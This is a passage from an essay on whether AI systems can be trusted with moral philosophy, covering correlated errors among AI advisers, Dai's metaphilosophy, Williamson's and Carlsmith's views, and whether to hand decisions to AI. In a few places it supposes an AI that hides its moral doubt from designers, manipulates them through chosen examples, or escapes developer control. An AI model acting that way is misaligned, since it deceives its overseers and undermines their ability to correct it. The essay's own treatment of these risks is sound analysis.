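So the advisers who share an error agree much more often, but their agreement raises the chance that they are right only from 80%, the figure for a single adviser, to 82.5%. If ten such advisers all agree, the chance falls to about 76%. On an ordinary question at least one of the ten usually makes a mistake, so they rarely all agree, but they always agree when the shared error misleads them.

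AIs can acquire the same error in many ways. They learn from much the same human writing, and on the ladder each generation also learns from the previous one's judgements. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) compared 1,000 AI-generated essays with 1,375 human ones. The AI essays' arguments were similarly complex in structure, but their claims were about a fifth as original. If several AIs tend to make the same few claims, they will often agree simply because none has thought of an alternative.

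Designers could estimate the shared error on questions they can check by counting how often all the advisers are wrong together, but they can't do this for moral questions. When a commenter on Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) proposed building successively better models of philosophical reasoning until they kept agreeing, Dai replied that every model might fail on whole classes of problems. Nobody would test for these failures, because nobody would know the problems existed. The figure of 15% is invented. A real figure would have to cover kinds of error that nobody has thought of, so it is as hard to choose as the probability that a search would find nothing if "something else" explained Mercury's orbit.

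### Whether philosophy has a method

Since his 2010 argument about priors, Dai has doubted that intelligence brings philosophical ability with it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* he asks what people are doing when they do philosophy, a question he calls *metaphilosophy*. One of his answers is that they are working on questions they have no established method for answering. A proof can end a mathematical dispute, but philosophers can always raise another objection, and then a reply to it.

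Dai compares philosophy to a kind of computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change its earlier answers. It counts as having solved a problem if it eventually settles on the correct answer, even if it never signals that it has finished. Such a machine can solve the halting problem in this sense. It first prints "runs for ever", then runs the program and changes its answer to "stops" if the program stops. Its final answer is always correct, but somebody who sees "runs for ever" can't tell whether that answer is final. Dai thinks philosophers are in a similar position.

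To explain why machine learning may struggle to copy this process, he divides it into three parts:

- proposing new ideas and arguments
- evaluating the ideas and arguments that exist
- changing how one does both, as a result of what one has already considered

An AI might learn to evaluate arguments from examples, and developers could then search for the arguments it rates most highly. But it would have few examples to learn from when it comes to proposing important new ideas, because such ideas are rare. The changes in how a philosopher thinks happen inside her head, so they don't appear in the training text. Dai sees no way to be confident that an AI that can only evaluate arguments would reach the same conclusions as human philosophers, especially in the long run. The results on rated arguments don't resolve this doubt, because they measure only the ability to evaluate.

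He worries partly about timing. In his 2026 interview with Forethought, he discusses whether AIs' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. An AI that was superhuman in those subjects but mediocre in ethics could offer people powers such as mind copying before any human or AI could say whether to use them.

Dai has also argued that training an AI to serve people could damage its philosophical reasoning. Philosophers haven't settled what morality is, so a competent thinker should be unsure. If moral realism is true, the right action may sometimes differ from what people want, so an AI that takes realism seriously can't be certain that it should do what people want. Training that rewards such certainty may push the AI towards a strong anti-realism, which gives it less reason to doubt that it should serve people. Or the AI might say that it is uncertain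 about morality in general but never apply the doubt to itself. It would then rule out the possibility that serving people is wrong, which its designers can state in one sentence. Alternatively, it might keep the doubt and learn to hide it.

A commenter replied that different systems could do these jobs. One would study philosophy without acting on its conclusions, and others would follow instructions without attempting philosophy. This would remove much of the conflict, but people would still have to decide whether to believe the first system.

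*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* considers a related worry, that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. Its rankings show no sign of this, since newer models still did better, but their many other improvements could hide such an effect. Designers could test for it more directly with pairs of arguments that share the same structure. For example, one might conclude that a soldier should sometimes disobey an immoral order, and the other that an AI should. A model that rated the first argument reasonable but kept finding flaws in the second would need to identify a relevant difference between soldiers and AIs.

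*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) explains the philosopher's view that philosophy is a science. He thinks it is a non-natural science, like mathematics, and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. It studies knowledge itself rather than the word "knowledge", as ornithologists study birds rather than the word "bird". It advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather than through a few visionaries. If he is right, an AI that can do other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, and many copies of it could work on small problems at once.

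The post concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right. One commenter asks why people understand how philosophy works so much less well than how other sciences work, if philosophy is just another science. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff's method, however imperfect, but nobody has produced anything similar for philosophy. Another commenter says philosophy differs from other fields because it is so easy to get stuck on a wrong answer, since contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and the world seldom provides evidence that the answer is wrong.

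This last point matters even if Williamson is right about methods. Philosophers and physicists may reason in much the same way, but developers can train an AI on physics problems with known answers and have a program mark its work, while philosophy has few such problems. Williamson's view therefore gives more reason to expect that AIs can do philosophy than that developers will know how to train them to do it or be able to tell when the training has worked.

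A critic of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) thinks philosophers could get more feedback than they do. He says that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without contact with reality, and that founding a company taught him more about his own values than reading would have. Dai asked which philosophical questions this could clarify. Experience can show people that they don't want what they thought they wanted, which is useful if morality depends on their attitudes, but it is harder to see how experience could show that creating a happy copy is wrong.

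### Philosophy as humans would do it

Dai and Williamson both write as if philosophy aims at correct answers. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), by Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, leaves open whether such answers exist in ethics. In his view, philosophy helps people decide how to apply their concepts to new cases. People who agree about cruelty to pets, for instance, might then have to decide whether to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no uniquely correct way to extend their principles to pigs, but they can still care that an AI does it in a way they would endorse on reflection. Teaching an AI to do this might be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics.

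Carlsmith separates an AI's ability to do such philosophy from its inclination to do so. A superintelligent system will probably know how people would extend their ideas to a new case, so he is more concerned about whether it will act on that knowledge. He also considers ethics especially hard to evaluate. Forecasters can practise on events that will happen soon, but neither an experiment nor a growing consensus can show whether a moral view is right.

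He thinks people can build powerful AI without solving all of this first. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or escape from its developers' control. Many philosophical mistakes do limited damage, and an AI that isn't sure can often ask. Its idea of honesty doesn't have to match the human one exactly, as long as it behaves honestly in the cases that matter. So he would first build AIs that follow instructions safely, then use them to work out how to handle the more delicate questions.

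He makes an exception for manipulation, which may not be able to wait, because people will rely on AIs to help with this research and any AI they consult could influence their conclusions. A superintelligent system might persuade people in ways they can't understand, so it would have to extend the human idea of manipulation to cases humans have never considered. The AI with the 900-page argument faces this problem when somebody asks for a summary. It could choose examples that help the designers see why copying is wrong, or examples that make them feel it is wrong, and the designers might not notice the difference. Telling the AI to ask when in doubt doesn't help much, because it could influence their answer by how it phrased the question.

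If moral realism is true, there may be moral facts that people would never accept even after careful reflection. An AI that does human-like philosophy, as Carlsmith proposes, would miss them too. He accepts that different people might reflect in different ways, so somebody still has to decide whose way the AI should follow.

### Handing over, sharing or waiting

Adelstein told Forethought that handing important decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. He thinks locking in current human values would be a catastrophe and letting the future drift would be barely better. The interview also covers whether people should be able to take back control. That matters a great deal if the plans above might fail, because people who can still reverse a decision don't need to be as sure of the AI beforehand.

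How sure they need to be depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting on a correct moral conclusion gains 1 unit of value, acting on a wrong one loses L units for ever, and waiting costs nothing. If the conclusion has a probability p of being right, acting is better on average only if

p/(1 − p) > L

When three independent advisers agree, the odds that they are right, p/(1 − p), are 64 to 1, so people should act unless a mistake would do more than 64 times as much harm as success would do good. With the shared error, that limit falls to 4.7 times. Someone who doesn't know how often the advisers share an error can't tell which limit to use, and the harm from an irreversible mistake about everybody's future could easily exceed both.

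A middle course, roughly Carlsmith's plan, is to let AIs advise and carry out limited tasks while people keep the largest decisions open. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill likewise warns against locking in today's best guesses, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet. He would steer towards a good future without aiming at one particular utopia.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, published in July 2026, Dai argues for more delay. He thinks that giving people more time or better assistants won't be enough, because people are not yet fit to build or oversee powerful AI. Among other faults, he says, they have no workable moral framework, care too much about status, are easily manipulated by plausible arguments and don't realise how bad they are at philosophy. He proposes that people spend a long time correcting these faults before they build extremely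 powerful AIs or other technologies. He is hopeful because people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on such faults over a very long time and may continue if nobody gains the power to stop them.

One difficulty with this hope is that the people who judge that morality has improved hold the latest moral views, and earlier generations might have called the same changes a decline. If nobody can check an AI's moral conclusions, it isn't clear how anyone can check that the past changes were corrections. Dai could reply that some old views, such as those in Shulman's examples, depended on factual errors, but this isn't true of all the changes he is counting on.

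The philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed a similar period called the Long Reflection in his book *The Precipice*, replied that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He also said he wasn't quite sure how to give "humans are bad at philosophy" a definite meaning. Ord and Dai may differ about when humanity would be safe. Dai reads the book as saying that people should first protect themselves from catastrophe and then reflect, but thinks they can't be secure until most of the correction is finished, because their own faults could derail it or make them stop too early.

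People who wait must still decide what to do in the meantime. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests starting with changes that nearly everyone accepts, such as ending poverty, and not pursuing any set of values to an extreme. He considers tying the future to the values people hold in 2026, but points out that earlier civilisations could have done the same with their own values and made permanent the rule that wives must obey their husbands.

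Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* describes how four people he knows in AI safety think about the problem. One expects an aligned AI to upload human minds to computers quickly and then let them answer the philosophical questions. Under that plan, people would have to go ahead with uploading before finding out whether they should.
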